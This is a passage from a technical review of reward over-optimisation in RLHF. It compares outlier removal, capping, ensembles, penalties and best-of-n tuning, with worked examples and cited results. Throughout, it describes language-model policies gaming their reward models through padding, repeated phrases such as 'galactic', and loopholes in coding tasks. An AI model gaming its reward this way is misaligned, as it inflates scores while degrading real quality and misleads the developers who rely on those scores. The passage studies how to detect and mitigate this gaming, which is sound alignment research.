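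MOP stayed low early in policy training and rose sharply later, as responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking appeared. It was lower when policies were trained against InfoRM than against a standard reward model. GPT-4 looked for known kinds of exploit, such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevant answers, so it could have missed unfamiliar ones.

In a standard reward model, outlying vectors did not reliably correspond to exploited responses, so a developer can't simply add this test to an existing model. The choice of distance measure also matters, because even with InfoRM, exploited and normal responses overlapped heavily when compared by straight-line distance.

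The researchers used the distance as a penalty on the reward and did not remove any responses. They had GPT-4 compare two Llama 2 7B policies trained with InfoRM, one with the penalty and one without. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy with the penalty in 28% of comparisons and the one without it in 24%. On prompts about harmful requests, where exploitation was more common, it preferred the policy with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the one without it in 16%.

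### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another warning sign is disagreement between reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. The team compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_5$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

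$$\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(r_1,\dots,r_5).$$

Suppose that one of five reward models gives a response 6 and the other four give it 1. The mean is 2 and the minimum is 1. The variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalised score is 0. A second response that gets 4 from all five models keeps a score of 4 under all three methods. If the developer had only the model that gave the 6, the first response would look better than the second.

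An ensemble thus doesn't penalise an excellent response for an extreme score if the models' scores agree. If the scores differ, it can lower the reward of a response that exploits reward model errors, even when the average score is ordinary. It can't detect an error that all five models share, such as a bias towards padding learned from the same comparisons. It may also penalise an excellent but unusual response because the models' scores for it differ.

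Coste and colleagues tested the ensembles in a gold-model experiment like Gao and colleagues', but flipped 25% of the preference labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between human labellers. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither the minimum nor the disagreement penalty led to over-optimisation. Using the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

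With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. The largest reward model in these experiments had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion.

In the later InfoRM experiments, GPT-4 compared Llama 2 policies on the same helpfulness prompts. It preferred the policy trained with InfoRM to one trained on an ensemble's minimum score in 44% of comparisons, and preferred the ensemble policy in 18%. When the alternative was a policy trained on a single standard reward model, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 59% of comparisons and the alternative in 14%.

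### Discouraging extreme scores in reward-model training

A developer can also try to prevent extreme scores in the first place. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimisation to the way reward models calculate a score from a vector $h$:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y),$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights. Doubling the length of $h$ without changing its direction doubles the score. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training rewards wide gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and Hong and colleagues found that it makes the lengths of these vectors vary excessively. The reward model then does worse on prompts and responses unlike its training data.

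Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. In their experiments, this restrained extreme scores and made the vector lengths more uniform, although the penalty doesn't rule out extremes, since scores of 10 and −10 also sum to zero. When they trained a policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models, regularising the reward model shortened responses by 40% and improved the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 7%.

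This method changes the scores but does not flag or discard any responses. An excellent response can stay at the top of the ranking with a less extreme score. A response that exploits the reward model but gets an ordinary score receives no special treatment, although the fall in length suggests that the method also reduces the reward for padding. If a developer applied the removal rule afterwards, the regularisation would change which responses are removed only if it altered the relative spacing of the scores. Halving every score, for example, would also halve the standard deviation and leave every z-score unchanged.

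### Penalties for repeated flaws

A method from 2026 has a language model read the responses and describe what is wrong with them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call it Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in responses that scored above their group's average, because those are the ones that training reinforces. If it finds the same habit on at least two prompts, it can write a new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

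$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers}).$$

A penalty leaves the list when the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and to write stories. With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. For counselling, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end of training. With Dynalize's penalties added, it peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 near the end. For stories, the averages near the end were 56.0 without the penalties and 60.8 with them. The model that wrote the counselling penalties also judged the benchmark, but scores from a different judge showed a similar gap.

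The exploits were mostly patterns that recurred across responses. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A score filter based on the batch mean would miss most responses with patterns this common, but Dynalize can penalise those responses even when their scores are ordinary.

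The penalty method also leaves an excellent response with an extreme score unchanged unless it has one of the listed habits. Even then, the response stays in the training data and loses half a point per habit. This can still be unfair to a particular response, because opening with "Okay" is a problem only when it is repeated across responses. The method can also miss rare exploits. A bizarre response that appears once and scores far above the rest may never reach the model that writes the penalties, and one example wouldn't be enough to justify a new penalty. The removal rule is best suited to catching this kind of response.

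Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model using the flaws they had found. They built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the retrained model without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Running Dynalize again with the retrained model revealed mostly different flaws.

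## What removal does during training, compared with capping

After flagging a response as suspicious, a developer has to decide how training should treat it. Removal drops the response from the update. Capping keeps the response but lowers its score to a ceiling, while saturation passes every score through a curve that flattens at the top. A penalty, like those in Dynalize, subtracts an amount from the score. Each treatment changes what the policy learns from the flagged response, and some also affect what it learns from others in the same group.

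### Removal as a change to the reward

Let $b$ be the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each score to get the advantage, and let $c$ be the removal threshold. If both are fixed, the average update with removal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)\le c\}\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for responses that stay and 0 for those that go. A removed response contributes nothing to this average. A response that scored exactly $b$ would also contribute nothing, because its advantage would be zero. Removal is therefore equivalent to training on a modified reward:

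$$\tilde r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } r(x,y)\le c,\\ b & \text{if } r(x,y)>c. \end{cases}$$

The update neither reinforces nor penalises the removed response directly. The modified reward rises with the score up to the threshold $c$ and then drops to $b$, so responses that score just below $c$ receive the highest reward.

Suppose the baseline is 1, the threshold is 3 and the KL coefficient is 0.5. If the KL penalty still applies to every response, the ideal policy under removal multiplies a response's reference probability by a factor about 45 times as large for a score of 2.9 as for a score of 3.1. With capping at 3, the factor for 3.1 would be about 20% larger than the factor for 2.9. An exploit that comes in degrees, such as padding, can therefore survive removal, as the policy can learn to pad just enough to stay under the threshold.

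The effect of removal also depends on whether the baseline includes the removed score. In the group of eight scores from 0.7 to 6.0, a rule with $k=2$ removes the 6.0, but the original mean of 1.625 includes it. If the developer keeps that mean as the baseline, the removed response counts as if it had scored 1.625, which is higher than any of the other seven scores. Those seven responses then have negative advantages, so the update lowers their probability and shifts some of that probability to the removed response.

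A simple policy that can adjust each response's probability separately shows the size of the effect. The gradient raises or lowers the log-probability score (the logit) of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(\tilde r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]\big).$$

If the eight responses are equally likely and no filter is applied, the term in brackets is 4.38 for the response that scored 6.0. Removing that response but keeping the old baseline lowers its term to 0.55, which is still higher than the 0.22 for the response that scored 1.3. Recomputing the baseline from the remaining seven gives 0 for the 6.0 response and 0.30 for the 1.3 response. The filter therefore has to run before the algorithm computes its baseline. In PPO, the critic must also train only on the remaining responses, or it will learn to predict the inflated scores.

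Training can't adjust the probability of each response separately in a real language model, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Reinforcing a moderately padded response can make heavily padded ones more likely too, including ones that the rule would remove. Removing a response also drops its KL penalty from the update. Capping keeps that penalty, which pushes against a response that has become much more likely than under the reference policy.

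### Effects on the rest of the group

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the treatment of one outlier changes every advantage. The table applies each treatment to the eight scores and then recomputes the mean and sample standard deviation. The lower ceiling, 2.09, is the median-based threshold for this group. The sigmoid is centred on 1.0, and the penalty subtracts 6 points from the top response.

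| Treatment of the 6.0 | Its advantage | Advantage of the 1.3 | Advantage of the 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.46 | −0.18 | −0.52 |
| Cap at 5.18 (mean plus two deviations) | +2.45 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Cap at 2.09 | +2.20 | +0.38 | −1.00 |
| Sigmoid | +2.38 | +0.07 | −0.75 |
| Penalty of 6 points | −2.15 | +1.05 | −0.43 |
| Removal | none | +1.39 | −1.39 |

Removing the response that scored 6.0 changes the advantage of the response that scored 1.3 from −0.18 to +1.39. If the outlier stays in, it raises the mean enough that training discourages the 1.3 response, even though it is the best of the seven ordinary ones. This is a strong argument for removal if the 6.0 response exploits the reward model. If it is an excellent answer, removal deprives the policy of its best example and strongly encourages a mediocre one.

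Capping and saturation barely reduce the advantage of the response with a reward of 6.0. A cap at 2.09 still leaves its reward far above the others, and the cap also shrinks the standard deviation, so dividing by it raises the advantage again. Both methods mainly restore the differences among the other seven responses. With a cap, GRPO still reinforces the top response more than its neighbours unless several responses reach the ceiling.

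Linear rescaling, such as dividing all the scores by 10 or mapping them to a range from 0 to 1, leaves the advantages in the table's first row unchanged. It can still matter in PPO, where it changes the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty and the values the critic has to predict.

### Thresholds that rise with the policy

The calculation above assumes a fixed threshold, but one recomputed during training rises as exploits become more common. The mixture used earlier, in which ordinary responses score $N(0,1)$ and exploits score $N(4,1)$, shows how quickly it can stop working. If $p$ is the share of exploits, the threshold at $k=2$ is

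$$\mu+2\sigma = 4p + 2\sqrt{1+16p(1-p)}.$$

The last column of the table shows how much higher the average advantage is for exploits than for ordinary responses, as a percentage of the difference without a filter. Removed responses count as having zero advantage, and the baseline comes from the remaining responses.

| Share of exploits | Recomputed threshold | Exploits caught | Exploits caught by the initial threshold | Exploits' remaining lead |
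|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.02 | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| 1% | 2.19 | 96% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 3.52 | 68% | 98% | 24% |
| 20% | 4.57 | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| 50% | 6.47 | 0.7% | 98% | 99% |

At first the rule removes almost all of the incentive to exploit the reward model. The few exploits that score below the threshold still score higher than most ordinary responses, so training reinforces them. If this makes exploits in general more common, the threshold rises, more of them fall below it, and the incentive grows. By the time exploits make up half of the responses, the rule has almost no effect.

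A threshold frozen at its starting value of 2.02 still removes about 98% of the exploits and keeps their lead at or below 2% of its unfiltered size, but at that point it also discards half of every batch. It removes high-reward responses whether the reward comes from exploitation or improvement, so the developer needs some other way to decide when to raise it.

The mixture assumes that exploits grow in number while their scores stay the same. There is evidence that reward models do face more unfamiliar responses as training continues. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) called a response unsupported if it contained a token that a model of the reward-training data treated as impossible at that position. The share of unsupported responses rose during RLHF. They paired each response with one from the starting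 policy and used a gold model to decide which was better. The proxy reward model chose correctly in 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, which is still above chance.

### Experiments with capping and saturation

Fu and colleagues ran the closest test of a moving limit, but they removed no responses. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's AlpacaEval answers with those of the starting model. It also graded answers on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10.

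Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score $r$ with the scores $r_{\text{ref}}^1,\dots,r_{\text{ref}}^M$ of responses that the starting model gave to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^m\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model, so PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response. This reward cannot exceed 1, however high the score. Fu and colleagues used ten reference responses per prompt, but one worked about as well.

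| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Response length relative to starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Capped at the running mean plus or minus one deviation | 0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Running z-score | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid centred on the reference policy's 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
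| Scaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

Capping scores at a running limit did no better than leaving them alone. In a separate comparison by Fu and colleagues, a fixed ceiling that replaced every score above 5.0 with 5.0 substantially reduced reward hacking over two passes through the data. Lowering the ceiling reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate.

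These final win rates exaggerate the difference between the methods, because a developer could have stopped the unshaped run before it collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. PAR helps by keeping the policy good for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less.

The results also come mostly from language-model judges. In a small human check, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses from a PAR run on a different dataset. They gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the judge in that experiment. They did not check the capped policy this way, but its low MT-Bench score and long responses leave little doubt that it failed.

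### Whether drift explains the failure of the running cap

Fu and colleagues don't explain why the running cap failed while the fixed ceiling helped. Drift is a plausible reason, though they didn't test it. A running cap limits how far one response can exceed current scores, but not how far those scores can climb over training. In the mixture, a cap set at the mean plus one standard deviation rises from 1.01 when exploits make up 0.1% of responses to 4.24 when they make up half. An average exploit, which scores 4, then falls below the cap.

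The log-sigmoid result fits this explanation. That method anchors its curve to the reference policy, and the trained policy's win rate declined during training but stayed near the starting model's instead of collapsing. PAR also takes its reference scores from the starting model.

Min-max scaling is a harder case, because its limits move too and yet it reached 67%. It computes

$$r_{\text{minmax}} = \frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},$$

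with the lowest and highest scores seen so far. A new record score widens the range, which reduces the value of each additional point. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, one point of proxy reward is worth 0.1. If the maximum rises to 15, it is worth only 0.05. A running cap does the opposite, since a higher mean allows the policy to collect full reward for scores that the cap would previously have cut off.

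Smaller rewards also make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005. Dividing rewards by 10 shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as raising that coefficient to 0.05. In their experiments with the unshaped score, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so min-max scaling may work partly because it strengthens the effective KL penalty. The running z-score weakens the reward less because it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range.

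So moving limits aren't always harmful, and drift alone can't explain the results in the table. The important factor seems to be whether higher scores still bring as much reward as before. Min-max scaling did eventually fail when Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, as its win rate declined while PAR's remained fairly stable. It may only have slowed over-optimisation, but the decline doesn't show that the moving limits were the cause.

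A fixed limit can also fail if the curve keeps rewarding the policy for reaching scores that are already unreliable. Fu and colleagues tried a shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-3(x-3)})$, where $x$ is the score relative to the starting model. It gives a reward of 0.05 at $x=2$, 0.5 at $x=3$ and 0.95 at $x=4$. The policy improved slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model. In the same experiments, win rates no longer closely tracked the reward model's preference probabilities once those exceeded about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over a reference response. Most of the shifted curve's rise occurs well above that level.

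### Training with and without a critic

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic in PPO. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and its errors distort the advantages. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. With their discount factor of $\gamma=0.999$, this bound is one million, too loose to explain the improvement. A stronger argument is that a final reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Removing a rare extreme score would also protect the critic, as long as the critic does not train on the removed response.

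Bounding the reward helped less in GRPO, which has no critic, than in PPO. With Gemma2-2B, GRPO remained stable on both the unshaped reward and PAR. With Llama 3.1 8B, the unshaped policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its proxy reward rose, while the PAR policy ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without shaping, at 84% against 81%.

### Finding the level at which reward becomes harmful

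The scores alone aren't enough to choose a value for a fixed ceiling. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) measured that value directly in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for having the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as a substitute for true reward.

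The researchers first maximised each of the two rewards separately, without a KL penalty. The evaluation score rose and then fell, and they called the reward level at its peak the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, they also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both. The surface peaked at a different pair of values, and training towards that pair worked better than training towards the separate proxy points. A ceiling that suits one reward model can therefore be wrong when a developer combines that model with another.

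Their best method, ξ-PPO, trains the policy to reach the proxy point on each reward, on average, while staying close to the starting model. The weight on each reward $i$ increases when the policy's average $v_i$ is below its target $\theta_i$ and decreases when $v_i$ is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the average back down. Neither removal nor capping does this, since neither gives a response less reward than the baseline merely for scoring too high.

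Setting both targets 10% too high made the policy optimise the rewards past the point where they were useful. Setting them 10% too low made it improve faster at first but level off at a lower evaluation score. The 10% refers to the average reward and can't be converted into a value of $k$, but these results show how much a modest error in placing the limit can harm training.

A variant closer to capping maximised the rewards while keeping each average at or below its proxy point. It respected the limits but performed worse than ξ-PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Even this variant did not limit the rewards of individual responses. A policy that scores 0 half the time and 4 the other half satisfies an average limit of 2, whereas a removal threshold of 3 would discard the responses that score 4.

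The approach also needs some access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues first used ten training runs to locate the proxy points. They then developed a version that searches for them in a single run, twice the normal length, by periodically checking the evaluation score. If people have to do those checks, they cost money, though far less than having people judge every response. The experiments cover one small model, one dataset and two rewards, so the 10% result may not carry over to modern RLHF.

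### When capping discards useful distinctions

Capping has a drawback when the reward model is right about the best responses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what reward a developer should give a language model if the original scores are accurate but a KL penalty keeps the model close to a poor starting policy. The paper treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer first commits to a reward between 0 and $B$, and the language model then responds with the policy that best balances that reward against the KL penalty.

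The optimal reward in this game is $B$ for every response whose original score is above a prompt-specific threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average original score. Suppose the eight responses in the running example are equally likely and $B/\beta=\ln 10$, so a reward of $B$ multiplies a response's weight by ten. The threshold is then 3.94, and only the response that scored 6.0 receives $B$. Its probability rises from 12.5% to 59%.

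The removal rule does the opposite with the same score. The game gives the better policy if the answer scored 6.0 is excellent. If that answer exploits the reward model instead, the game amplifies the error, although the bound $B$ limits how much more likely the answer can become relative to other answers.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary cap by using Qwen3-8B to answer Reddit-style prompts. They applied the rewards during text generation, without retraining the model. They replaced the hard threshold with a sigmoid because the threshold was too sensitive to small changes in score. The table gives the average original reward under Controlled Decoding and ARGS, two generation methods that use reward estimates to choose tokens. The starting model averaged 2.95.

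| Reward treatment | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Cap | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Sigmoid at the optimal threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

With Controlled Decoding, the cap erased almost all of the gain over the starting model, but with ARGS it did slightly better than no cap. Wang and colleagues argue that capping makes the best responses indistinguishable from acceptable ones. But their optimal hard threshold also gives equal rewards to all responses above it, so this can't be the whole explanation. Unlike an ordinary cap, their method also widens the difference in reward between responses just above and just below the threshold.

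The same reward model guided generation and produced the averages in the table, so these figures can't show whether the cap discarded real quality or reward-model error. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their method with unshaped rewards and min-max scaling, but not with the cap. Their results for min-max scaling were less favourable than Fu's. They suggest that an outlier can squeeze the other scores into a narrow range. In the eight-score example, min-max scaling gives the 6.0 a reward of 1 and puts the other seven between 0 and 0.11.

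### Discarding compared with punishing

Removal does not directly train the policy to stop producing an exploit, whereas a penalty does, by giving the exploited response a negative advantage. The penalty's effect may not last, though, as Baldo and colleagues had to reintroduce some penalties after dropping them.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a flat penalty for detected hacking in language models that could earn reward through a loophole. The penalty allowed true reward to recover and keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

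Discarding worked well when it was done before reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed every hacking example from the supervised fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training and true reward reached about 0.78. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so the model does not learn from those that are removed. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples and can rediscover an exploit after each removal. The results support removing exploits before the policy has learned them, but the researchers identified the exploits using information about true reward, which is not available when filtering by a score threshold.

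*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* compares discarding experiences with penalising them, in a small simulated world where an agent should push a box upwards but can collect a false bonus instead. Before storing a new experience, the method trains one temporary copy of the agent with it and another without it. It then estimates how well each copy would perform and rejects the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. Discarding rejected experiences worked better than storing them with a large negative reward.

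This happened because, once the stored data contained many punished experiences, the temporary copies also learned to avoid the exploit. The method could then no longer predict where a new exploitative experience would lead, and its checks became less reliable. The removal rule makes no such predictions, so this result gives it little support.

A better argument for discarding high-scoring responses rather than penalising them is that a score threshold also catches many ordinary responses. In the mixture with 0.1% exploits, penalising every response that scores above 2 would punish about 24 ordinary responses for every exploit. A cutoff of 3 would still punish between one and two. Discarding an ordinary response only fails to reinforce it, whereas penalising it trains the policy to avoid it.

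A penalty makes more sense when the developer has a detector that does not rely on the score. Dai and colleagues assign the minimum value to tokens that their model of the reward-training data does not support. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the method leaves their values unchanged. The policy can then pursue high scores on familiar responses, where the reward model is more accurate, while the penalty discourages unfamiliar responses even if their scores are ordinary. The penalty will also discourage a good answer that uses wording absent from the reward-training data.

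## Removing outliers when choosing among sampled responses

During reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so the mean and standard deviation that set the removal threshold change too. A developer who samples from a fixed policy and keeps the best response avoids this problem. Exploits can't become more common as sampling continues, and the developer can draw hundreds of responses to each prompt to estimate the threshold more precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold $\mu + k\sigma$ estimated from $n$ responses has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{(1+k^2/2)/n}$. For $k=2$, that is 0.61 standard deviations with eight responses and 0.12 with 200.

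Large samples also make it practical to calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each prompt, which avoids the offsets between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that these offsets can change the outcome when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps, say, the top 30%.

Drawing more samples raises the highest score without making the reward model more accurate, so best-of-n searches further into the range where a response could be chosen because of a rare scoring error. With 200 normally distributed scores per prompt, a rule that removes scores more than two standard deviations above the mean ($k=2$) removes four or five responses per prompt on average. With $k=3$, it removes at least one response on only 24% of prompts.

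### Choosing preference pairs by reward position

The closest test of dropping the top response comes from work on DPO. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, along with those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These seven positions give 21 pairings, each with the higher-scoring response preferred and the lower-scoring one rejected. They trained a policy on every pairing for each of four models from the Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B families, then repeated 11 pairings with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 responses per prompt.

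On average, the highest of 400 normally distributed scores is about three standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the response nearest $\mu+2\sigma$ instead of the top-scoring one is therefore similar to applying the removal rule with $k=2$ and taking the highest-scoring remaining response. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates from the 400-response experiment.

| Rejected response | Highest score preferred | $\mu+2\sigma$ preferred | Change (percentage points) |
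|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% | −2.7 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% | +1.6 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% | +0.1 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% | −1.4 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% | −7.2 |

Dropping the top response raised the win rate by 1.6 points in the best pairing and lowered it in three of the other four. The largest drop probably occurred because the two responses had become so similar, since training on pairs with close scores worked poorly throughout the study. The gain could be chance, because a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. With 200 responses per prompt and the rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$, preferring the highest-scoring response gave a win rate of 48.1%, and preferring one at $\mu+2\sigma$ gave 48.2%. Across all four models, Xiao and colleagues report that pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ did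 best in most cases. Preferred responses with lower scores did worse, so the results support choosing a response near the top but don't settle whether to drop the very highest.

They also tried using the response nearest $\mu+3\sigma$ or $\mu+4\sigma$ as the preferred response, again with 200 per prompt, and found no real difference from using the highest-scoring one. This is weak evidence about a rule with $k=3$, because the response nearest either point was usually the highest-scoring one. The highest of 200 normal scores averages only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

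Changing the rejected response made a much larger difference. With 400 responses per prompt and the highest-scoring one preferred, rejecting a response at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses worked better with fewer responses per prompt, giving win rates of 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20. The gain from using $\mu-2\sigma$ is a reason to avoid extremely low-scoring responses as rejected examples, but it isn't evidence about whether high scores are reliable.

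Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. Pairs of extremes produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They argue that the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, until the log-sigmoid in the loss flattens and the policy has little left to learn. This argument treats both extremes alike, so dropping the highest score should also help when the lowest stays in, but performance fell by 2.7 points. A second problem with the argument is that DPO's loss depends on the policy's own probabilities, not on the reward model's scores. Another possible explanation is that the very worst responses have obvious defects, so the policy learns little from them about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one.

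The paper's final method keeps the highest-scoring of all $n$ responses as the preferred response and uses the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response. The paper describes this rejected response as a substitute for the one at $\mu-2\sigma$, although the lowest of five normal scores averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Win rates generally rose as $n$ increased from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop between 100 and 200 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the highest scores had mostly been reward-model errors, a larger $n$ should have made the policies worse. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes a strong reward model, so a weaker one might give a different result.

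### The hacking threshold in best-of-n

For best-of-n, the usual alternative to removing responses is to sample fewer of them. Khalaf and colleagues use the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which stronger selection lowers true reward. In best-of-n, this is the value of $n$ at which Gao and colleagues' fitted curve peaks. Kwa and colleagues' simulations with normal errors showed that not every reward model has such a threshold.

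To calculate the threshold, let $u$ be a response's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and $t(u)$ the average true reward at that percentile. The average true reward under best-of-n is

$$F(n) = \int_0^1 t(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

and the hacking threshold is the $n$ that maximises it. The weight $nu^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$ as $n$ grows, so a fault at the very top eventually decides the result.

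Soft best-of-n weakens the selection without reducing $n$ by picking response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. A $\lambda$ of zero gives a random choice, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. With raw scores, this can be weak protection against an outlier. In the earlier group of eight, with seven scores from 0.7 to 1.3 and one of 6.0, $\lambda=1$ still picks the 6.0 about 95% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles when they tune $\lambda$, so the size of an outlier's lead doesn't affect the result.

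They tested this method on 60,000 responses that a small language model wrote to one prompt. By design, true reward equalled proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as proxy reward rose. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around $n=50$.

They did not test removal, but a simpler version of the same fault shows how removal might compare. Suppose true reward equals $u$ up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed and the developer knows their mean and standard deviation.

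| Method | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| One random response | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 (the hacking threshold) | 0.62 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.07 |
| Soft selection on percentiles, large sample, best $\lambda$ | 0.59 |
| Best-of-50 after removal at $k=1.5$ | 0.91 |
| Best-of-50 after removal at $k=1.645$ (95th percentile) | 0.93 |
| Best-of-50 after removal at $k=2$ | 0.23 |

Removing outliers does far better than the alternatives if the threshold is at or slightly below the score where the fault starts. Soft selection can't match it, because it never gives a lower-scoring response a better chance of being picked than a higher-scoring one. But a threshold slightly too high loses most of the benefit. At $k=2$, bad responses between the 95th and 98th percentiles remain, and best-of-50 picks one about three-quarters of the time.

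Khalaf and colleagues find the best $n$ or $\lambda$ with a tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, which needs true-reward scores for some responses. Because the policy is fixed, the developer has to collect these scores only once. The same scores could help set the threshold for removing outliers.

A second experiment used small proxy reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n eventually over-optimised, a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the peak gold score and avoided the decline. The best choice was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the proxy's scores, when the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout.

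The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, adds one, samples that many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For uniformly distributed scores, this almost exactly reproduces the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007. Sampling this way takes little compute, but it does not exclude extreme scores, and the true reward of the selected responses also rose and then fell as $m$ increased.

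### Adjusting the strength of selection

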